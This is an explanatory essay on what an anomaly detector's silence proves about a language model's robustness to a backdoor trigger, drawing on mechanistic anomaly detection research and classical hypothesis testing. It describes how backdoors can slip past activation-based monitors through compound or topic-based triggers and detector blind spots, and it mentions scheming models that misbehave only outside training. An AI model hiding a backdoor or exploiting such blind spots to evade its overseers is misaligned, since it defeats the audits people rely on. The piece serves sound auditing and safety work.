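# What an absence of detected anomalies can and cannot show about a model's robustness

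## What does an anomaly detector test, and what does "robust to a pattern" claim?

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that differ from those that someone has accepted as normal. In neural networks, researchers usually apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A detector compares the activations on a new input with those recorded on trusted inputs, and flags the new input if they differ enough. People who work on AI safety want such tools because a model can have behaviour that ordinary testing never reveals. The best-studied case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger.

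An auditor hears that a language model may have a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase. The auditor records the model's activations on 5,000 ordinary prompts, then runs a detector over 2,000 new ones, some of which contain the phrase. The detector flags none of them, and the auditor writes, "The model is robust to the trigger phrase." The procedure is reasonable, and the lack of flags may well be useful evidence, but the auditor's conclusion claims much more than the detector measured.

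### From activations to an alarm

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and turns it into another list, which goes on to the next layer. The lists can be long (1,024 numbers in the last stage of one common image classifier), and they hold the information the network has extracted from the input in a form that people can't read directly. A detector only needs a way to measure how far one list is from many others, so nobody has to interpret the numbers.

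Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built detectors in the typical way in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They ran a reference set of trusted prompts through a model and saved the activations. For each layer, they computed the mean of the saved activations and their covariance, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. These statistics are the detector's entire description of "normal". They then ran new prompts and gave each an anomaly score, a single number for its distance from the reference set. An auditor who wants alarms rather than scores must also choose a threshold above which the detector flags an input.

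The score is often the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. For activations *a*, reference mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*:

d(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. On the reference set, each averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. One new input yields (14, 14) and another yields (14, 6). Each of these numbers is two standard deviations from its average, and the two points are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 6.3, because (14, 14) follows the usual trend and (14, 6) breaks it. A threshold of 4 would flag only (14, 6).

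The formula works best if normal activations form a single smooth cloud, roughly a bell curve in many dimensions, but they often don't. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined image classifiers, where the usual method fits one mean per class of image and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. In several models, the activations had much heavier tails than a bell curve, and the anomaly score depended largely on the overall size of the activations. Large activations scored as odd and small ones as normal, whatever the picture showed. Plain black or single-colour images produce small activations, so they often went unflagged even though they look nothing like photographs. Rescaling all activations to the same length before measuring distance improved detection consistently across 44 models, but an auditor has to know about the problem to apply this fix.

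Two rates describe a detector once it has a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of cases with a given pattern that it flags; the rest are misses. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, a higher threshold buys fewer false alarms at the price of more misses. The two rates differ in how easily anyone can learn them. To fix the false alarm rate, an auditor needs only normal inputs: the usual practice in research, which Müller and Hein follow, is to place the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. To learn the detection rate, the auditor needs examples of the pattern at work, and an auditor who had those would hardly need the detector. (The labels in this literature can mislead. Müller and Hein count normal images as the "positives",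 so their false-positive rate is the share of odd images that slip through, 58.2% for one strong classifier on one test set before the rescaling.)

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector should flag about 100 of 2,000 normal prompts. If the auditor's detector flagged none, either the threshold was much higher than usual, which also lowers the detection rate, or the prompts were less unusual than those in the reference set.

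Researchers usually compare detectors by a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses one called AUROC instead of relying on accuracy, because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right when anomalies are rare. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

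A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If every anomalous input scores higher than 90% of normal inputs and lower than the remaining 10%, the AUROC is 0.9. But if the threshold is set so that 5% of normal inputs exceed it, the detector catches no anomalies.

Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no anomaly score beats the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability among anomalies divided by its probability among normal cases. The auditor can estimate the denominator from the reference set, but estimating the numerator requires knowing what the anomalies look like. A detector fitted only to normal data has to replace the numerator with a guess. Using the Mahalanobis distance amounts to guessing that anomalies lie far out in directions where normal activations hardly vary.

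### The diamond in the vault

So far "unusual" has meant unusual numbers, but safety researchers want to catch outputs that come about for an unusual reason. Paul Christiano set out that aim in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group; ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In one scenario, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very well what they will show over the next hour. On every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but this time because a robber will swap in a fake between two frames or tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same, so nobody can tell the cases apart by checking the output, but the explanation that held on the trusted examples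 (light bounces off a stable object) no longer holds.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such cases. It differs from a search for strange inputs because, as Christiano notes, a model may handle an outlier in the normal way and an innocuous input abnormally. It also differs from a search for harm. If no trusted example contains an attempted robbery, a clever defence that foils the robber also keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence as well as the theft.

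Nobody has pinned down what a "reason" inside a network is. Christiano's post says that ARC lacked an adequate notion of explanation, and Erik writes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Working detectors therefore measure something their designers hope will track the reason, commonly the distance between activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether its loss (its measured error) on the new input rises and falls together with its loss on trusted inputs. If the two hardly move together, the new input probably depends on different mechanisms.

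To test an anomaly detector, researchers need models in which they already know what it should find. Keenan and colleagues note that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, so researchers use backdoored models instead. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves when a trigger is present. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they can count how often the detector misses it. It is still unclear how well backdoored models stand in for scheming ones. Researchers train the bad behaviour into a backdoored model directly, whereas Erik observes that the worry about a scheming model is that it would behave badly without ever having done so in training.

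Johnston and colleagues' experiments show that even an artificial test needs careful design. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. In the original version of this test, a detector could do well just by registering that the name was not Alice, even if it was insensitive to how the model reached its answer. So the researchers used sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names, built the reference set from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested on hard questions with names new to the detector. With one exception, detection got worse or did not improve. They also excluded models that had failed to learn the Bob behaviour, since those models had no such behaviour to detect. An auditor can't do this, because the auditor doesn't know whether the behaviour is there.

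### Four claims in one sentence

The auditor's sentence runs together four claims:

- The detector flagged nothing: every tested input scored below the threshold.
- Nothing unusual happened inside the model: it produced its outputs on the tested inputs by the same mechanisms as on the reference set.
- The model lacks the pattern: it has learned no special response to the phrase, whether or not anyone has ever seen such a response.
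- The model is robust to the pattern: the presence of the phrase changes the model's behaviour by no more than a stated amount, over a stated range of inputs.

The auditor observed only that the detector flagged nothing, which can happen even when something unusual is going on inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the Alice and Bob models, learned to switch to the faulty rule when judging the sentiment of a text, but the detectors separated its Bob prompts from its Alice prompts poorly. A Bob prompt for this task could easily stay under the threshold while the model was using the faulty rule, which is the behavior the detector was meant to catch.

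Even if the auditor's detector never misses an unusual mechanism, the model may still have the pattern. Keenan and colleagues list triggers that combine several phrases, and others that depend on a topic rather than fixed wording. Suppose the auditor's phrase works only alongside a second phrase, and none of the 2,000 prompts contains both. The model then processes every prompt in the ordinary way, and the detector correctly flags nothing, even though the backdoor is in the weights. I think this limitation matters more than the detector's misses, because improving the detector cannot remove it.

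The problem is that the auditor used a tool for checking single inputs to support a claim about a whole model. ARC distinguishes between these two tasks. In attack detection, the defender receives the backdoored model together with the triggering input, and only has to recognise that input as an attack. In the other task, the defender receives a model "at rest" and must either say whether it contains a backdoor or produce an input that triggers it. A public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, posed the problem in this form. ARC expects attack detection to be radically easier, and Erik also considers it more tractable than extracting the trigger from the model. This helps in deployment, where an attacker has to send the trigger past the detector to use the backdoor, but in an audit the detector receives the trigger only if the auditor happens to include it among the test inputs.

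Even a model that lacks the pattern may not be robust to it. One trigger that Keenan and colleagues illustrate is a small checkerboard that makes a backdoored classifier answer "airplane". A clean classifier has learned nothing about checkerboards, but it may still misname a bird if a large one covers the bird's head, because the patch hides features it uses to identify the bird. Conversely, a model that has learned to end its letters with a different greeting whenever the phrase appears may still count as robust, if the stated amount of change allows for a different greeting.

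A claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour must stay stable, under what change to the input, over what range of inputs, and within what tolerance. The auditor specified only the phrase. A checkable claim could be that inserting the phrase anywhere in a customer's letter of up to 500 words changes the share of replies that disclose account details by less than 0.1 percentage points. An anomaly score measures a distance between activations, not a change in that share, and a small distance can go with a large difference in what the model does.

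## What does failing to reject the null hypothesis show?

In statistical terms, the auditor's detector runs a significance test on every prompt. A significance test starts with a default claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the data would be very unusual were the claim true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the activations on the prompt come from the same distribution as those in the reference set. The detector flags a prompt when the test rejects this hypothesis, so the absence of a flag means only that the test failed to reject it.

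The null hypothesis can be true even if the model has the pattern, and false even if it doesn't. For example, if a backdoored model receives an ordinary prompt, the backdoor stays inactive and the null hypothesis is true. If a clean model receives a prompt in a language that the reference set doesn't contain, the null hypothesis is false.

The null hypothesis can even be false for every input in a test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), an earlier experiment with Alice and Bob models, used Alice's easy questions as the reference set and measured how well a detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The paper used this design because trusted data may be available only for easy cases. But both Alice's and Bob's hard questions come from a different distribution than the easy ones, so a perfect test of the null hypothesis would have flagged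 both groups and been useless for telling them apart.

Similarly, if the phrase never occurs in the reference set, the auditor's prompts that contain it come from a different distribution, and their activations almost certainly do too, if only slightly. So the auditor knew before running the detector that the null hypothesis was false for those prompts. The lack of flags shows only that the difference was too small, or of the wrong kind, for this detector to register.

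### P-values for anomaly scores

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To compute it for an anomaly score, the auditor needs to know how scores are distributed for normal inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute p-values without assuming that this distribution is a bell curve or has any other particular shape.

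The auditor fits the detector on, say, 4,001 of the 5,000 reference prompts and holds back the other 999. The detector then scores the held-back prompts and the new one, and the auditor counts how many of the held-back prompts score at least as high as the new prompt. With *n* held-back prompts, and high scores counting as odd:

p = (1 + number of held-back prompts scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

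If 39 of the 999 score at least as high, p is 40/1,000, or 0.04. Leaving ties aside, a new prompt from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. An auditor who flags every prompt with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore has a false alarm rate of 1%, however complicated the network is.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of prompts that the auditor might have held back. With one particular set of 999, the actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds, with a probability the user chooses, for the particular set held back, though this sometimes reduces power. They also warn about pooling p-values into one verdict on a whole batch. The p-values are slightly correlated because every test prompt is compared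 with the same held-back prompts, and a standard way of combining them, Fisher's combination test, then produces too many false alarms. With three times as many test prompts as held-back ones, and many of both, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%.

These guarantees concern only false alarms. If the auditor's "anomaly score" were a random number unrelated to the model, the p-values would still be valid. The detector would flag 1% of normal prompts, as guaranteed, but it would also flag only 1% of the prompts that set off the backdoor.

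If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values are equally likely, so a p-value of 0.9 is no more typical of a normal prompt than 0.1, and it doesn't mean the prompt is very probably normal. By Bayes' rule, a high p-value should raise confidence that a prompt is normal only if anomalous prompts get high p-values less often than normal prompts do, and the p-value alone doesn't show whether that is the case. With the random score, it isn't, because prompts that set off the backdoor get a p-value of 0.9 just as often as normal prompts do.

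### Can anyone accept a null hypothesis?

In the 1920s, the statistician Egon Pearson raised a version of the auditor's problem with his colleague Jerzy Neyman. As Salsburg recounts in *The Lady Tasting Tea*, a popular history of statistics, Pearson asked how he could know that data follow a bell curve when one test fails to reject it, since another test, perhaps one nobody had discovered yet, might have done so.

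R. A. Fisher, who developed most of the significance tests now in use, wrote in 1935 that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved", a passage that *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* quotes. In Fisher's applied papers, though, Salsburg finds that he took a large p-value, usually above 0.20, to mean that any effect was too small for an experiment of that size to detect. The auditor could draw a similar conclusion about the phrase and the detector, but it would be a much more modest claim than "the model is robust".

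Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, wrote that no test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. One such rule might be to reject the hypothesis if a number calculated from the data exceeds a threshold and to accept it otherwise. Accepting a hypothesis under such a rule is a decision about how to act. Neyman (1957), in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, explained that "accept" was short for "abstain from rejecting".

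Anyone who follows such a rule can make two kinds of error. The first is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which for a detector is a false alarm. The second is accepting a false one, which is a miss. Neyman and Pearson compared weighing these errors to a court's choice between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. The two risks can be controlled mathematically, but how to balance them depends on the consequences of each error.

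The decision view suits a detector that screens messages to a deployed model, because someone has to let each message through or stop it. It would also suit an auditor who said, "I'll approve this model, and my procedure wrongly approves at most one backdoored model in twenty." But the auditor has to know the miss rate to say that.

Fisher disliked the whole approach. The summary of his 1955 paper, reprinted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2017), attributes the talk of acceptance and of errors of the second kind to misapprehensions. In the paper, he objected that the null hypothesis alone is not enough to calculate how often such errors occur. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) conceded the point but drew the opposite lesson, that a testing problem doesn't make sense until someone specifies which other hypotheses might be true.

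Neyman also accused Fisher of the fallacy he condemned. In early field trials with fertilisers, Fisher and his followers tested for interactions, such as nitrogen working better when the soil also has phosphate. If the interactions weren't significant, they analysed the results as if there were none, although Frank Yates, one of Fisher's followers, wrote that negligible interactions were "rather rare". They recommended running such trials with only three, two or even one replicate. Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three replicates this method of analysis could produce misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested.

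Both sides accepted that the null hypothesis alone doesn't determine the miss rate. For the auditor, this agreement matters more than the quarrel, because a detector fitted to normal data has only a null hypothesis.

### Power against what?

A test's power, or detection rate, depends on which alternative to the null hypothesis is true, so it can only be stated for a specific alternative. Neyman illustrated this with a treatment that either succeeds or fails. The null hypothesis is that it succeeds at most half the time. An experimenter tries it 15 times and calls it beneficial only if it succeeds at least 12 times, which keeps the risk of a false positive below 2%. If the true success rate is 60%, the experiment has a 9% chance of revealing the benefit. If the true rate is 70%, the chance is about 30%, and if it is 99%, the experiment is almost certain to reveal the benefit.

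A treatment's success rate is a single number, but for a detector that looks for anything unusual, the alternative hypothesis covers every possible distribution of activations except one. The detector's power may be close to 100% against activations far outside the reference set and barely above the false alarm rate against activations that differ slightly. It can even fall below that rate if the anomalous inputs lie closer to the reference mean than normal inputs do. The auditor therefore has to ask how often the detector catches a specific kind of anomaly, such as prompts in which a particular phrase makes a particular kind of model disclose account details.

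Once someone has named an anomaly and collected examples, researchers usually report an AUROC, and a simple model turns that into a detection rate. Assume that normal inputs have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that anomalous inputs follow a bell curve of the same width with mean d′. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

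AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33, because 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that value. The detection rate is the share of anomalous scores above the same threshold:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

An AUROC of 0.74, for example, gives Φ⁻¹(0.74) = 0.64 and d′ = 0.91. The anomalous scores are centred 1.42 standard deviations below the threshold, so only about 8% of them exceed it.

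| AUROC | d′ | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.91 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 72% | 90% |

If a detector's scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half the anomalies when it is limited to false alarms on one normal input in a hundred. Real scores may not fit this assumption, and the detection rate at the same AUROC can then be much higher or lower. This calculation gives a first estimate, but a detection rate measured at the actual threshold is better.

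On one task in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.726 at the best layer of the Mistral model, which converts to a detection rate of about 7%. The average AUROC over all layers was only 0.549, which converts to less than 2%, hardly better than flagging prompts at random. An auditor is more likely to get the average result than the best one, because finding the best layer requires examples of the anomaly.

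### The trouble with "negative" results

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments, because the word suggests that the trial has shown there is none. One of their examples compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that number, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. At the conventional 5% significance level, a trial of two identical treatments would also have had a 5% chance of a significant result. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely whether the treatments were identical or differed by the worthwhile amount, but the researchers concluded that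 they were equally effective.

This lapse wasn't rare. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without significant results, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. A series of such results doesn't establish that there is no effect either. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, 19 found no significant effect, but together the 24 trials showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Misreading of the individual results had long delayed the drugs' acceptance. Likewise, if several weak detectors flag nothing, the number of detectors alone isn't reassuring.

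Neyman argued that before treating an interaction as absent, an experimenter should ask how large it would have to be to cause a serious mistake, and how likely the experiment was to detect one of that size. That probability was often about one half, in which case failing to detect an interaction "does not mean very much". He thought deciding in favour of the null hypothesis was justifiable only if the probability was large, "say .95 or greater". Under the bell-curve model, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate meets that standard only if its AUROC against the named anomaly is at least 0.9975.

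### Power from the same data

An auditor who takes this advice may calculate the power from the audit's own results. Suppose the prompts containing the phrase score on average 1.4 standard errors higher than the others. In a one-sided test, that gives a p-value of 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. The auditor assumes that the true difference equals the observed one and calculates that a repeat of the audit would have a 40% chance of a significant result. Statisticians call this figure "observed power".

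Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, proved that observed power adds nothing to the p-value, because the p-value completely determines it. In this kind of test, a p-value of 0.08 always gives an observed power of 40%, and a p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%. A non-significant result therefore never has high observed power. Worse, observed power is lower when the data fit the null hypothesis better. If the difference had been only 0.5 standard errors, the p-value would have been 0.31 and the observed power 13%. Someone who thinks high power makes a null result more convincing would have to say that the first audit supports the null hypothesis better than this result would, even though the audit found a larger difference.

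Hoenig and Heisey also rejected Neyman's recommended calculation, which uses an important effect size chosen in advance instead of one taken from the data. In one of their examples, an estimate of 2 is not quite significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of 4, so by Neyman's reasoning an effect that large looks unlikely. But 4 lies inside the interval, so the data haven't ruled it out. Hoenig and Heisey recommend reporting the interval instead.

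Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against extending criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection. That seems right for detectors. Measuring the detection rate on separate examples, before or after the audit, gives an auditor information that the audit's own p-values don't contain. An auditor who knows only that the detector flagged nothing needs that rate to interpret the result. But an auditor who has the scores should use them too, because prompts with p-values of 0.011 and 0.8 both go unflagged at a 1% threshold and shouldn't be treated alike.

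Confidence intervals also show which effects a study has excluded. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticised a trial's conclusion that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The trial's confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk, close to the 25% it was designed to detect.

### Reversing the burden of proof

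A null hypothesis of "no difference" favors anyone who hopes to find no difference, because using fewer test prompts, a higher threshold or a worse detector makes it more likely that the test will find nothing. Hoenig and Heisey note that people who judge product safety or environmental damage often want the null hypothesis to be that a harmful effect exists. In this approach, called equivalence testing, the investigator chooses the smallest effect that would matter, Δ, and the null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large. The data support the conclusion that the effect is negligible only if they reject this hypothesis.

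For the auditor, the null hypothesis could be that inserting the phrase changes the share of replies that disclose account details by 0.1 percentage points or more. A small or noisy test will usually fail to reject this hypothesis, so the auditor can't claim robustness. If the model is robust, more data make that easier to show. Under the usual null hypothesis, more data can make it harder, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes significant. The reversed test also needs different data, because the auditor has to compare replies to prompts with and without the phrase.

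Researchers can also reverse the burden of proof for a single input if they have planted a similar backdoor in a model and recorded the scores of prompts that trigger it. The null hypothesis is then that the new prompt's score comes from the same distribution as those scores, and the p-value depends on how many of the triggering prompts score at least as low as the new one. Under the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.74, the usual test at a 1% false alarm rate passes 99% of normal prompts, while the reversed test clears only about 8% of them if it is allowed to wrongly clear 1% of triggering prompts. Clearing a prompt this way is evidence against only those backdoors that affect the score the way the planted one does.

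## How much should a silent detector change one's belief?

An auditor whose detector has flagged nothing will often hear that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, the maxim in Altman and Bland's title. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that the maxim is wrong under probability theory.

If an alarm would raise the auditor's probability that the model has the pattern, silence must lower it. The probability before a test has to equal the average of the possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the auditor starts at 10% and an alarm would raise this to 50%. If silence left it at 10%, the average would be above 10%. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that can confirm a hypothesis can also disconfirm it.

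The proof doesn't show how far silence lowers the probability, and Yudkowsky accepts that the effect may be very small. The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar view in the 2009 paper to which Strevens was replying. His main example is a search for fossils of an intermediate form between two living species. Finding one would support the hypothesis that the species have a common ancestor, so failing to find one must count against it to some degree. But fossils form rarely, and expeditions miss most of them. Sober therefore read the maxim charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence.

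On that reading, the maxim and its critics are compatible. Both sides can also agree that silence is no evidence against a pattern if an alarm was no more likely with the pattern than without it, which was the problem with the octreotide trial. The same is true if nobody looked. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" could mean that explorers searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched, and only the former counts against Bigfoot. Strevens likewise sets aside an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Silence from a detector that crashed before it scored any prompts is no evidence either.

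### When is an argument from ignorance sound?

Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second can be a good argument if someone has tested the drug properly. Its strength depends on how often the tests detect toxic drugs, how often they wrongly implicate safe ones, and how likely the drug was to be toxic beforehand.

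Some philosophers say the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument weak without explaining why. If a failure to disprove ghosts were good evidence for them, citing it would meet the burden of proof. The failure is poor evidence because people doubt that any available test could detect a ghost, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

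A railway timetable is at the other extreme. If it doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables are supposed to list every stop. Many cases lie in between. Suppose Smith hasn't told the organiser of a staff picnic that he isn't coming. His silence is a good reason to expect him if everyone else has replied, and a poor one if nobody has. An auditor who reports that no prompt raised an alarm would like readers to treat the report like a timetable, but has to show that the audit was as complete.

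People seem to grasp some of this without doing the calculation. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff rate arguments from 0 to 10, and varied the source's reliability, the listener's initial belief, and whether the argument was positive or negative. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable ones 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller difference.

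### The likelihood ratio of silence

To calculate how much silence should change a belief about a model, the auditor has to count each model as one case and define an alarm as the audit's overall verdict on that model. The audit raises an alarm for a share *d* of the models with the pattern (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the models without it (the false alarm rate). These rates differ from the detector's rates for single prompts, because an audit can also miss a pattern that none of its test prompts triggers.

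The audit is silent for a share 1 − *d* of models with the pattern and a share 1 − *f* of models without it. The likelihood ratio of silence compares the two:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

A prior probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the detection rate is 95% and the false alarm rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio for a silent detector is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.051. A silent detector therefore lowers the odds to 0.0056, a probability of about 0.6%. If the detection rate is 8%, the likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93, and the probability falls only to 9.4%.

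If the weaker audit is run on 1,000 models, 100 of which have the pattern, it raises an alarm for 8 of those 100 and misses the other 92. Of the 900 models without the pattern, it raises an alarm for 9 and is silent for 891. The pattern is therefore present in 92 of the 983 models for which the audit is silent, so silence lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.4%. An alarm would raise it from 10% to 47%, because 8 of the 17 alarms are correct. An auditor can reasonably take this audit's alarms seriously and still treat its silence as almost no evidence that the pattern is absent.

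Hahn and colleagues show that this imbalance is common. If the prior is 50% and the test is better than chance, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever the detection rate is lower than the share of normal cases it correctly passes. With a false alarm rate of 1%, this holds for any detection rate below 99%.

The false alarm rate hardly affects how much a detector's silence should change one's belief. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% changes the likelihood ratio by less than 1% if the detection rate stays the same. The ratio depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which the auditor is less likely to know.

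### Eddington's net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington described an extreme case in his 1938 lectures, published as *The Philosophy of Physical Science* and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*. A scientist who studies fish casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net can't catch anything smaller, and the scientist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish."

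The catch would have been the same whether or not the sea was full of tiny fish, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Statisticians call this a selection effect because the net determines which fish the scientist can observe. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* contrasts such a net with one that samples at random. If a tenth of the fish in a pond were less than six inches long, a random sample of 100 would have about one chance in 38,000 of containing none that short. With a net that catches only bigger fish, the same result would be certain. Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree one should account for how the evidence was collected, though they disagree about how.

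A detector's blind spot is a class of patterns that it flags no more often than normal inputs. For instance, a pattern may change activations only in directions in which normal activations already vary a lot. If the detection rate for such patterns equals the false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1, so silence should not change one's belief about whether the pattern is present. If the detection rate is lower than the false alarm rate, silence counts slightly in favour of the pattern. An auditor who defines an anomaly as whatever the detector flags excludes these missed patterns by definition.

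Eddington's scientist also concludes that all sea creatures have gills. This is false, because whales have lungs, but whales are too big for the net, and the onlooker doesn't object. Someone who knows about one blind spot can still miss others.

### Why repeating the audit may not help

The auditor usually doesn't know whether the pattern lies in a blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does if the model has it. Of 1,000 models, 900 lack the pattern, 50 have it where the detector can register it, and 50 have it in a blind spot. Repeated silent audits with new prompts eventually rule out the 50 models whose pattern the detector can register. They can't separate the 50 models with the pattern in a blind spot from the 900 without it, because the detector raises alarms equally rarely for both groups. The probability that the model has the pattern therefore falls toward 50/950, or about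 5.3%, but never below it.

In general, let *b* be the chance that the pattern, if present, lies in a blind spot, and let *d* be the detection rate outside it. Write *r* for the ratio (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). After *k* silent runs, the likelihood ratio is:

L(k) = b + (1 − b) · rᵏ

As long as *d* is greater than *f*, the second term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. The first term stays the same, so no amount of silence can lower the odds below *b* times the prior odds. With prior odds of 1/9 and *b* = 0.5, that limit is 1/18, which is again a probability of 5.3%.

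The table gives the probability that the model has the pattern, starting from 10% and with a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Silent runs | 95% detection, no blind spot | 95% detection, 50% chance of blind spot | 8% detection, no blind spot | 8% detection, 50% chance of blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.5% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 5.4% |

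If there were no blind spot, fifty silent runs of the weak audit would be better evidence than one silent run of the strong one. This is the usual case for repeating a test, but it assumes that the runs are independent, so that a miss on one run doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. A possible blind spot breaks this assumption. In the strong audit, the first run has a 48% chance of catching the pattern, averaged over whether it lies in the blind spot. If the first run is silent, the chance that the pattern, if present, lies in the blind spot rises from 50% to 95%. The second run then has only a 5.5% chance of catching it. (Running the same detector on the same prompts is worse still, since it normally gives the same scores and adds no evidence at all.)

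Adding a second detector helps only if it can detect some of what the first one misses. Two detectors that measure Mahalanobis distance at the same layer, with the same reference set, probably share many blind spots, and if they share all of them, the floor stays at 5.3%. If the second detector also has a 50% chance of being blind to the pattern, independently of the first, there is a 25% chance that both are, and the floor falls to 2.7%. How much the misses of real detectors overlap has to be measured experimentally.

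To lower the probability from 10% to 1%, the auditor would have to get the chance of a blind spot below about 9%, no matter how many runs the audit includes. After a few silent runs, it makes more sense to investigate what the detector can miss than to run it again.

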